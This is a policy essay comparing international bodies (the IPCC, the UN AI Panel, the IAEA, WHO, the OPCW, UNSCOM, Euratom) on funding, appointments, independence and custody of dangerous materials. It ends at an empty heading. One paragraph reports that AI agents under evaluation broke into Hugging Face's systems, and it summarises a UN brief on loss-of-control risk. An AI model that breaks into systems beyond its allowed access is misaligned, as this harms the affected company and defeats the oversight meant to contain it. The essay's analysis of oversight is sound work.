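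But the procedure puts a lot of trust in one person. Bengio has warned publicly for years about catastrophic risks from AI, so a government that dislikes the report can dismiss it as his opinion more easily than it could dismiss a text its own delegates had approved. Britain also commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, so the experts' independence depends partly on the British government not interfering.

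### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Like the IPCC, it assesses existing research, but it must report every year and may publish shorter briefs in between. Its remit excludes military AI, which includes some of the uses governments most want to keep secret.

Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, whose author had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the bloc wanted states to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and didn't settle how the Panel would write its own rules.

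More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, balancing regions, disciplines and sexes and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two could share a nationality. The members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

The Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting.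 Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian member with reported links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements, a sensible request given how the OPCW had handled dissent over Douma.

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore helps lead both of the main international assessments of AI. If he is wrong about something important, the second assessment is less likely to correct it.

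### What the Panel published in 2026

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after it was appointed and a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects that the report covers, from the state of AI science to human rights and child safety. The Panel found that AI was advancing faster than scientific understanding of it, and that policymakers might not have clear evidence until it was too late to act.

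It also named countries. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. These figures were somewhat easier to publish than the material deleted in 2014, because governments are often proud to lead in AI and no treaty yet uses a country's share of computing power to decide its obligations. If one did, these figures would become as contentious as emissions by income group.

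The next publication by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was a harder test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that stopping these agents gives no assurance that humans can reliably control more capable ones. The brief separates what happened from what might happen later, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

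An IPCC-style approval session would probably have struggled with a text that criticised a leading American company's safeguards. The Panel needed nobody's permission, but its speed had drawbacks. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the Council on Foreign Relations' article notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The press release also declares that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which may be a stronger claim than one incident supports. In contrast, The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that several members warned against apocalyptic language the same day. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the latter.

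Guterres strongly supported the brief, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that day on keeping AI under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort, and that the declaration pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. The brief is very unlikely to have caused the declaration, since diplomats normally negotiate such texts beforehand, but the declaration suggests that some governments wanted the kind of evidence the Panel was providing. The United States had already objected to the Panel's existence in February, before the Panel had made any findings.

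The Panel's independence is less secure than its name implies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the July report leaves open how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The UN provides the secretariat but has no right to review or approve the findings. The companies' influence may be the bigger problem. Kumari reports in *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* that the Panel found that AI developers design most current safety tests and that governments depend on what developers choose to disclose. The Panel can't inspect developers, so a company can shape its findings by withholding results.

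### Can a consensus procedure keep up with AI?

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. For the 2014 report, governments approved the chapter outlines in October 2009, four and a half years before they approved the mitigation summary. On the same schedule, an AI assessment finished in November 2026 would follow an outline approved in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its authors could update the chapters, but the outline would omit much of what policymakers now ask about.

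Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The AI Safety Report of February 2026 put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. By July, the UN Panel put the number using conversational AI at more than a billion, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The two counts may not cover quite the same products, but figures this far apart would be too imprecise for planning a response to an epidemic.

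One compromise is to let governments edit by majority vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council that could amend the Panel's language by a two-thirds vote on each change, and could add dissenting footnotes. No single government could then block a sentence. But if the council's votes mirrored the General Assembly's, an amendment would need 129 of 193 votes. The bloc of developing countries has 134 members, so it could rewrite any finding if it voted together. Under this rule, governments might have made the same deletions in 2014 after less debate.

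Scientists can also cause delay. According to The National, Ressa said that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This protects the Panel from embarrassment, but scientists may agree about a new danger only after it has done harm, as happened when WHO waited for clear evidence that COVID-19 spread between people. The Panel's mandate allows it to report before its members agree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's task as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The Panel could, for example, tell a minister that a third of its 40 members expect a serious risk within two years, which would be more useful than saying nothing until all of them agree.

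Line-by-line approval therefore seems poorly suited to AI. It is too slow, it gives reluctant governments a chance to remove text that bears on their own responsibility, and it has committed governments to the findings less than its defenders hoped. Governments could still approve the broad questions every few years and attach signed comments to the answers. This would prevent them from deleting text, though the scientists could no longer claim that every government had endorsed their words.

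The UN Panel has not yet published a finding that would cost a powerful state much money or greatly limit its freedom of action. If it does, that state can't edit the text, but it could try to influence who sits on the next panel. The terms of all 40 members end in February 2029, when the Secretary-General will again recommend a list of members and the General Assembly will vote on it.

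## How much control do states have through money, appointments and withdrawal?

Governments can't edit the UN AI Panel's reports or the inspectors' findings on Syria, but they fund the agencies, choose their heads, supply much of the intelligence that inspectors use to decide where to look, and can withdraw. Influence over a head's job is more serious than influence over the budget, because if a head softened a finding to keep the job, nobody could rely on the agency's findings any more, whereas a head who cancels inspections for lack of money can still report honestly on the ones that go ahead.

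### Who pays the bills?

Part of each agency's income comes from assessed contributions, the membership fees that states owe under a formula based mainly on national income. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, which are gifts that the donor may earmark for a particular purpose or stop at any time. (The IPCC charges no fees. It lives on gifts of a few million Swiss francs a year, which is possible because its authors work unpaid.)

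| | IAEA | WHO | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | €442 million regular budget for 2026; €759 million with gifts and work that has no funder yet | $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | €83 million for 2026 |
| Share from assessed contributions | 58% of all revenue in 2024 | About a quarter, if the United States pays nothing | Nearly all of the €83 million; gifts for particular projects come on top |
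| Largest payers | United States and China, together about 45% of the regular budget | China for fees; the Gates Foundation is among the largest givers | United States, about 20% |
| Unpaid fees | €48.8 million at the end of 2024 | About $260 million from the United States | About a quarter of the 2026 budget, in November 2026 |

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the top payer's basic rate at 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. China pays 20% at the UN, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. An AI agency that used the UN formula would therefore depend on the United States and China for about two-fifths of its fees.

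A large contributor can harm an agency just by paying late. In June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to a European Union statement, EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency did not shut down in August, but its planners had to decide which work to postpone without knowing when the money would come. In APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, two former officials call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour". They note that the only penalty for not paying is that a member loses its vote after more than two years of arrears, so a state can pay late every year and keep its vote.

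The UN has a similar rule, and it is much harder on poor countries. The Spokesman-Review reported in January 2026 that Venezuela, which owed $38 million, had lost its vote in the General Assembly, while the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion and still had its vote.

The OPCW came closer to stopping work. In November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. As of October, the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. If it has paid nothing since, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap:

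€83 million × 0.25 ≈ €21 million missing

€17 million × 0.80 = €13.6 million still owed by the United States

Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where a team had found more suspected weapons equipment weeks earlier. Elbalad News' *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* reports that a suspension from January could also disrupt investigations in Ukraine.

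The United States had welcomed the work in Syria, so it was probably not withholding money to change a finding. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had said two leading non-proliferation agencies facing funding limits directly advanced American security. A spokesman said the department valued the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of the OPCW's budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*. Whatever the motive, a lack of travel money would keep inspectors out of Syria.

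### How earmarking steers the work

The main contributors have kept the IAEA's regular budget tight for decades. For 2026 the members froze it at the 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists €159.4 million of operational work that the regular budget doesn't cover. Each of these projects has to wait until a government or another donor chooses to pay for it.

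Donors' choices shape WHO's programme. Polio eradication took up about a fifth of its spending for much of the 2010s, largely because the Gates Foundation and other donors gave money for it. As a result, WHO had many people looking for polio and fewer working on problems that no donor had chosen to fund. Donors could have this effect without anyone falsifying health data.

Earmarked money also can't easily fill a gap elsewhere. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000, but Elbalad News reports that the money went to trust funds for purposes such as the Syria missions and training, so it did not reduce the shortfall in the general budget. Voluntary contributions are also less predictable than assessed ones. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) shows that voluntary contributions fell by 11.7% in a year when assessed contributions rose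 by 2%.

Poorer members also complain about the IAEA's budget. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) argued that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical help for developing countries dependent on voluntary contributions. The first claim is wrong, since verification takes 39% of the operational regular budget. But voluntary contributions do fund most technical cooperation, so a country that mainly wants cancer clinics has some reason to think richer members set the priorities.

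### The American exit from WHO

President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025. He had also given notice in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. The 2025 order blamed WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and failing to show independence from its members' political influence. It also called the American payments unfairly large. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. The notice period ended on 22 January 2026, with the United States still owing about $260 million.

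WHO began cutting long before that date. The United States had been its largest funder, providing roughly 18% of its money. In May 2025 the members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion WHO had first proposed. WHO cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, and in November 2025 it forecast that it would lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, about a quarter, by June 2026. The American exit contributed to these cuts, as did reductions in aid by several European governments.

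Some services stopped within weeks of the funding cuts. By early March 2025, 167 WHO-supported health facilities in Afghanistan had closed for lack of money, leaving 1.6 million people without the care they provided. WHO also warned that a network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories might shut down, because the United States had been its only funder. The late detection of Ebola in Congo in 2026 cannot be clearly attributed to the cuts, because the fighting there could explain the delay on its own.

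The remaining members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20%, after an equal rise two years earlier. This didn't make up for the missing American fees. The United States had owed 22% of the total, so the others had been paying 78%:

0.78 × 1.20 ≈ 0.94

WHO will therefore collect about 6% less in membership fees than it was owed before the latest increase, and it has also lost the larger voluntary contributions from the United States.

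The American withdrawal greatly reduced what WHO could do, but there is no sign that the loss of American money influenced its findings. In April 2025 the White House said on its website that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory leak. Two months later WHO's advisory group judged an animal origin better supported, which is not what one would expect from a group trying to win back its largest funder.

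The United States also lost influence over WHO by leaving. It can no longer vote on the budget or the next Director-General, and if it pays nothing, China's share of the fees WHO receives rises from 20% to about 26%. This was an odd result, because the US government thought China had too much influence there.

### How states choose and remove the heads

A head of the IAEA, WHO or OPCW who wants another term must keep enough governments content. The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and may reappoint the same person without limit. WHO's Executive Board nominates up to three candidates, and the Assembly elects one by secret ballot for a five-year term, renewable once. The OPCW's Executive Council recommends a candidate, and the Conference appoints the head for a four-year term, also renewable once.

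The OPCW's members went further in 2002 and removed the agency's head midway through his term. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the agency since it opened in 1997, and the members had unanimously given him a second term in 2000. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the American government was building a case for war. The United States accused him of mismanagement and of launching ill-judged initiatives without consulting members. Its motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March 2002, and it then called a special session of the Conference. Members there feared that the United States, the agency's largest funder, would stop paying or leave. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

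Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, after his successor had taken office and the United States had invaded Iraq, the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that international officials would have no protection against political pressure if member states could remove an organization's head simply by saying they had lost confidence in him. It awarded Bustani his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages.

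Bustani's dismissal changed what the OPCW did, because the effort to bring in Iraq lost its main advocate, and Iraq did not join until 2009. The dismissal did not overturn any inspection result. It is doubtful that it helped cause the war, since other inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and the invasion went ahead anyway. Some of the complaints about his management may also have been fair, as the agency was short of money and the abstaining governments were not quick to defend him. But the members never tested those complaints in a proper procedure, and the next head almost certainly saw that members could remove a director-general without doing so.

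In the same week of April 2002, governments voted 76 to 49 to replace the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, with Rajendra Pachauri of India, whom the United States backed. A year earlier, the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. If the aim was a milder assessment, it failed. The 2001 report had called it likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and the 2007 report, under Pachauri, called it very likely.

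A large funder doesn't always get its way. After Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, contradicted the American case on Iraq in 2003, the United States opposed a third term for him. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American intelligence had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats. But few governments joined the campaign against him, no rival candidate came forward, and the IAEA's Board reappointed him by consensus in June 2005.

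His successor, Yukiya Amano, considered himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including Iran, according to a US envoy's 2009 diplomatic cable. The cable damaged trust when WikiLeaks published it, and Iran has cited it ever since. The agency's reporting in 2018 is better evidence of how compliant Amano was. Trump left the nuclear deal that year and had good reason to want a report of Iranian cheating, but Amano's staff continued to report that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

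### Grossi's candidacy

Grossi presents a different problem, because in 2026 he was running for UN Secretary-General while still serving as IAEA Director General. Argentina, his own country, nominated him. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. The United States, Russia and China, which were on opposite sides of the dispute over Iran, could therefore each block him.

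On 27 August, less than two weeks before the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, Grossi spoke in Washington about the UN's unpaid bills. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* quotes him as saying of the American decision to withhold money, "I don't find it illogical". He added that states were obliged to pay their assessed contributions. Even so, his response was remarkably gentle, given that his own agency had a cash crisis and the United States was its largest contributor.

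No published finding on Iran shows signs of influence from Grossi's candidacy. His reports continued to distinguish what inspectors had verified from what they could not check, and slanting them to please the United States would have displeased Russia. But the candidacy damaged trust in the agency, because Iran already accused it of serving Washington and could now point out that Grossi needed US consent for his next post. He could have avoided this by handing the Iran file to a deputy or by stepping aside during the campaign.

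### The inspectors who carried other people's microphones

Inspectors also depend on states for information because they have no spies. Satellite pictures and tips from governments have led them to important sites, as in North Korea in 1992. The danger is that a government will want something in return for its help.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several intelligence services passed on leads.

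Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, so from 1996 UNSCOM ran its own eavesdropping operation, with help from Israel and Britain, to learn how Iraq's security services were moving them. The same services also protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence wanted to listen to them for its own purposes. In 1998 the United States took over much of the listening and gave UNSCOM little of what it picked up. *The Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's video system for monitoring Iraqi sites, without telling the commission.

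On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began four days of bombing Iraq, and their targets included the security services that the eavesdropping had covered. The inspectors had left just beforehand, and Iraq did not let any back for almost four years. Iraq had complained about spies for years, and in this case the complaint was partly true, but it was easy to dismiss because Iraq had been hiding weapons at the same time.

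The scandal did not discredit UNSCOM's technical work. UNSCOM had destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and exposed a biological programme that Iraq had denied, and American searchers after 2003 found no stockpiles that it had missed. Its last report is more open to dispute. The United States and Britain used it to justify the bombing, and Russia accused UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, of writing it to suit Washington, which he denied. Iraq had obstructed inspectors as the report described, so the argument was over whether a few serious incidents outweighed the visits that had gone smoothly.

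When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it sensibly made the new commission's inspectors UN employees, so that no government paid their salaries. The commission's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence but gave none back. He later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites intelligence services had suggested, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. No comparable spying scandal has come to light from his inspections, but they lasted less than four months, so the arrangement was tested only briefly.

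### Does dependence also buy accountability?

Governments can reasonably reply that an agency nobody could defund or overrule might waste money, protect bad managers or hold on to mistakes, and that its officials would not be accountable to voters. WHO's record supports this. In 2021 an independent commission found that WHO staff were among the aid workers accused of sexually abusing women during an Ebola outbreak in Congo. The European Commission suspended funding for WHO's programmes there, and WHO adopted stricter rules and hired more investigators. This pressure was justified and did not interfere with WHO's medical findings.

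The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* notes that the US Congress has withheld or conditioned money for particular UN activities in previous years. Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026) reports that the bill holds back 10% of the American contribution to any UN agency until the State Department confirms, among other things, that the agency vets staff for links to terrorism. That is ordinary oversight, but the agency must also be taking "credible steps to combat anti-Israel bias", a condition about opinions, and the State Department decides what counts. An agency would therefore have a financial reason to hesitate over a technical finding that embarrassed Israel.

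Withholding large sums is also a crude way to improve management. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026) describes how the Trump administration demanded sweeping UN reforms in exchange for continued support. Agencies under this sort of pressure do find savings, but they tend to cut what they can stop quickly, such as travel, which an inspectorate needs for most of its work.

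### Do the usual remedies work?

Reformers most often ask for assessed contributions, the fees that members owe, to make up a larger share of an agency's funding. WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise their fees from less than a fifth of its income to half of its core budget by 2030–31. This reduces earmarking, because the staff and the members as a whole decide how to spend the fees, but it doesn't protect an agency from a large member that refuses to pay. The OPCW relies on fees for nearly all its regular budget, and by late 2026 it was closer to suspending its work than WHO was.

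A lower cap on any one state's contribution would address that weakness more directly. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, proposed a 10% cap for the UN in 1985, but smaller contributors did not want to make up the difference and large ones were reluctant to lose influence. Lost contributions are also easier to replace when the budget is small. When the first Trump administration stopped funding the IPCC in 2017, European governments made up the few million dollars it had withdrawn.

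Reserves help when states pay late but do little when they never pay. The OPCW's €8 million reserve would cover about five weeks of its €83 million budget. In May 2026, IAEA members discussed a proposal to enlarge the agency's own reserve, and EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* acknowledged that repeated cash shortages had shown the risk.

An endowment would give an agency income that no government could stop each year. It would have to be large. If the fund could safely pay out 4% a year, replacing the American fee at the OPCW would take €425 million, and replacing the whole budget would take about €2.1 billion:

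€17 million ÷ 0.04 = €425 million

€83 million ÷ 0.04 ≈ €2.1 billion

None of these agencies has been funded by an endowment, so there is little evidence about how well one would work. The UN University in Tokyo has had an endowment since the 1970s, started with $100 million from Japan, and it still needs grants for much of its work. An endowment for an AI agency would be small compared with what the leading companies spend on data centres, but governments would have to pay before they knew what the agency would find.

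Single terms for agency heads, which reformers proposed for WHO after COVID-19, would cost little, but there is little direct evidence for them because these agencies have nearly always allowed second terms. A single term would not have saved Bustani, whom the members removed with three years left to serve. He needed a rule that let members dismiss a head only for proven misconduct and after a hearing, and a tribunal that could suspend the dismissal before a successor took over. A single term would not have stopped Grossi from looking for his next post either, and it might have made him start sooner. A ban on seeking another international office until a year or two after leaving would address that, but it would put off some able candidates.

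## Has an international body ever held dangerous materials or run the facilities?

The IAEA counts uranium that belongs to governments and companies, and OPCW inspectors monitored the national ships and plants that removed and destroyed Syria's chemicals. Neither agency held the dangerous material itself. In 1946 the American government proposed a body that would have held such material.

### The plan to own the atom

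The idea came from a small board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its nuclear expert. The board reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. The board's report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority under the UN the exclusive right to mine uranium, run the plants that make bomb material and do research on nuclear explosives. Countries could run safe reactors and do most other research under licence. The report rejected a treaty policed by inspectors because it held "no promise of adequate security".

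A monopoly of this kind makes cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, any government with an enrichment plant is breaking the rules, and nobody needs to work out what the plant is for. (Diplomats have argued about the purpose of Iran's plants for more than twenty years.) The consultants also thought that able scientists would rather join a body that did research and ran plants than one that only policed others.

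The consultants relied on geography rather than guards to stop governments from seizing the Authority's plants on their own soil. A UN military guard, they wrote, "could be little more than a token". According to the text at Atomic Archive, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles so that a country that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead over the others, which could seize theirs. It would also keep stocks small and, where possible, dilute them. The consultants estimated that a government would then need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give other countries time to respond.

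Parts of this look weaker now. Diluting uranium helps, because a thief must enrich it again, but there is no comparably reliable way to make plutonium unusable in bombs. The expectation of a year's warning also assumed that the thief had not secretly prepared everything else needed for a bomb. Still, the consultants had recognized that a body holding dangerous materials without an army needs an arrangement under which stealing them isn't worthwhile.

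### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments that no Security Council veto could stop. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

The order of the steps was another obstacle. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. On 19 June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed first banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and then discussing how to verify the ban. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, whereas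 Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

A more tactful plan, without Baruch's clause on the veto, probably wouldn't have changed the Soviet answer, though the clause made refusal easier to defend in public. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes documents from Stalin's files that show he gave some ground. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he could have blocked them. He had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko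 concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. In 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

### A nuclear bank that stood empty

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of international holding in a weaker form. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an agency that would store it, protect it and supply it for peaceful uses. The IAEA opened in 1957 with this as one of its main purposes. The United States offered it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg.

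Hardly any countries wanted uranium from the IAEA. Countries building reactors could buy fuel directly from the United States, or from the Soviet Union if they were its allies, and both suppliers preferred to choose their customers and set the conditions. The IAEA arranged some small sales between governments but kept no stockpile. The clauses about guards and storage remained in its Statute but were not used.

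The agency finally acquired a reserve in 2019, after donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from a charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The reserve consists of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, that is about one full load of fuel for a large reactor.

The IAEA says it owns and controls the uranium reserve, while Kazakhstan operates it and Kazakh law governs its safety and security. The Astana Times reported in advance that the agency would operate the reserve, but the IAEA's account fits better with AKIpress (2019), which names the Ulba plant as the operator. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needs its neighbours' cooperation to deliver the fuel, and AKIpress also mentions agreements with Russia and China on moving the uranium to and from the site.

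A member can ask for fuel only as a last resort, when a power station's supply has broken down and neither the market nor another government will help. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards case before the Board, so Iran wouldn't qualify. The Director General decides whether a request meets the Board's criteria and only has to keep the Board informed (IAEA, 2017). This is unusual freedom for an agency head, perhaps because the Board agreed on the criteria before it had a particular country to disagree about. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant operator as saying that there had been no requests since the reserve opened.

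How dangerous is the reserve? If the uranium is enriched to about 5%, near the usual limit for power reactors, it contains:

90,000 kg × 0.05 = 4,500 kg of uranium-235

4,500 kg ÷ 75 kg = 60 significant quantities

That is nearly six times the figure for Iran's 60% stock, but the comparison is misleading because a thief would have to move dozens of heavy steel cylinders to an enrichment plant, which Kazakhstan does not have, and run the plant for months. These obstacles are largely why the IAEA was allowed to own the uranium.

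Uranium much closer to bomb grade has gone to governments instead. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from the same Ulba plant to Tennessee. In May 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to AFP's *Leader offers uranium storage* (2026). Grossi argued that the fuel reserve showed Kazakhstan could store it safely, while Trump said the United States would dig the uranium up and destroy it, in coordination with Iran and the IAEA (TVN24's *Gdzie może trafić irański uran?*). Iran has refused to part with it. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its security council, said in November that Iran would not remove "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

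### Smallpox in two national freezers

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before WHO's vaccination campaign ended it. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two collections, now held at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

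WHO has no store of its own, though it could have asked for one. Its committee oversees all research with live smallpox virus, and the World Health Assembly has instructed it to inspect both laboratories every two years. The inspectors have limited powers. When they visited Atlanta in May 2017, only two of them could enter the long-term store, and they saw no work with the virus because the laboratory was shut for maintenance, according to WHO (2018). They asked for records showing that fumigation of the isolation hospital worked, but did not get them. They concluded that the laboratory met international standards, but their report "places no responsibility on the WHO" for what happens there, and the CDC would be responsible if the virus escaped.

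The inspections have continued despite political conflict. Inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, and Atlanta in the spring of 2026, three months after the American government declared that it had left WHO. They found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction (WHO (2026)). Each laboratory has sent observers to the other's inspection. This may partly explain why the inspections have continued, since a government that refused WHO might lose the chance to observe the other country's laboratory.

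WHO has a mandate to inspect VECTOR, but its visits have been irregular. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months. COVID-19 explains much of the delay, but the gap also included a gas explosion that injured a worker at VECTOR in September 2019. Russian officials said that no dangerous virus was involved, and outsiders had to rely on their account.

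WHO also can't know about virus that nobody has declared. In July 2014 workers found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storage room at a government laboratory near Washington (Time's *Smallpox Virus Found in Unsecured Government Lab*). The laboratory had no authority to keep them, and two still contained live virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, claimed after he defected that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the tonne as a weapon while it held one of the two authorised collections. Inspections of the authorised freezers could not have ruled out such production.

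WHO has also been unable to end the arrangement. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the remaining virus in June 1999, then postponed this to 2002, and later postponed it again without setting a date. Both holders wanted to keep the virus for research. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping it and that another review is planned by 2029. The research has produced some useful drugs and vaccines, so keeping the virus may be the right decision, but the Assembly could not have enforced a decision to destroy it.

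WHO came a little closer to holding viruses in 2021, when it opened its BioHub, a collection of samples that countries can contribute to and laboratories elsewhere can use. It began with coronavirus variants. A Swiss government laboratory in Spiez stores the samples, with Swiss staff and guards. WHO's role is to sign the contracts that govern who sends what and who may use it. Countries join by choice, and the BioHub has remained small.

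### Title without custody

Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1958, went further on paper than WHO or the IAEA. Its treaty makes the Community the owner of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in its member states, while material for weapons is exempt. The power companies holding the material have an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to Euratom's supply rules and inspections. The Community therefore owns the fuel in a French power station, but its officials have never had to store or guard any of this material.

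Britain's departure from Euratom showed how little its legal title to nuclear material meant in practice. Britain was storing more than 100 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 12,000 significant quantities. When the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, ownership of most of the nuclear material passed to the bodies that already had the right to use it, but the plutonium stayed where it was, under the same British guards.

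### Plants that several countries ran together

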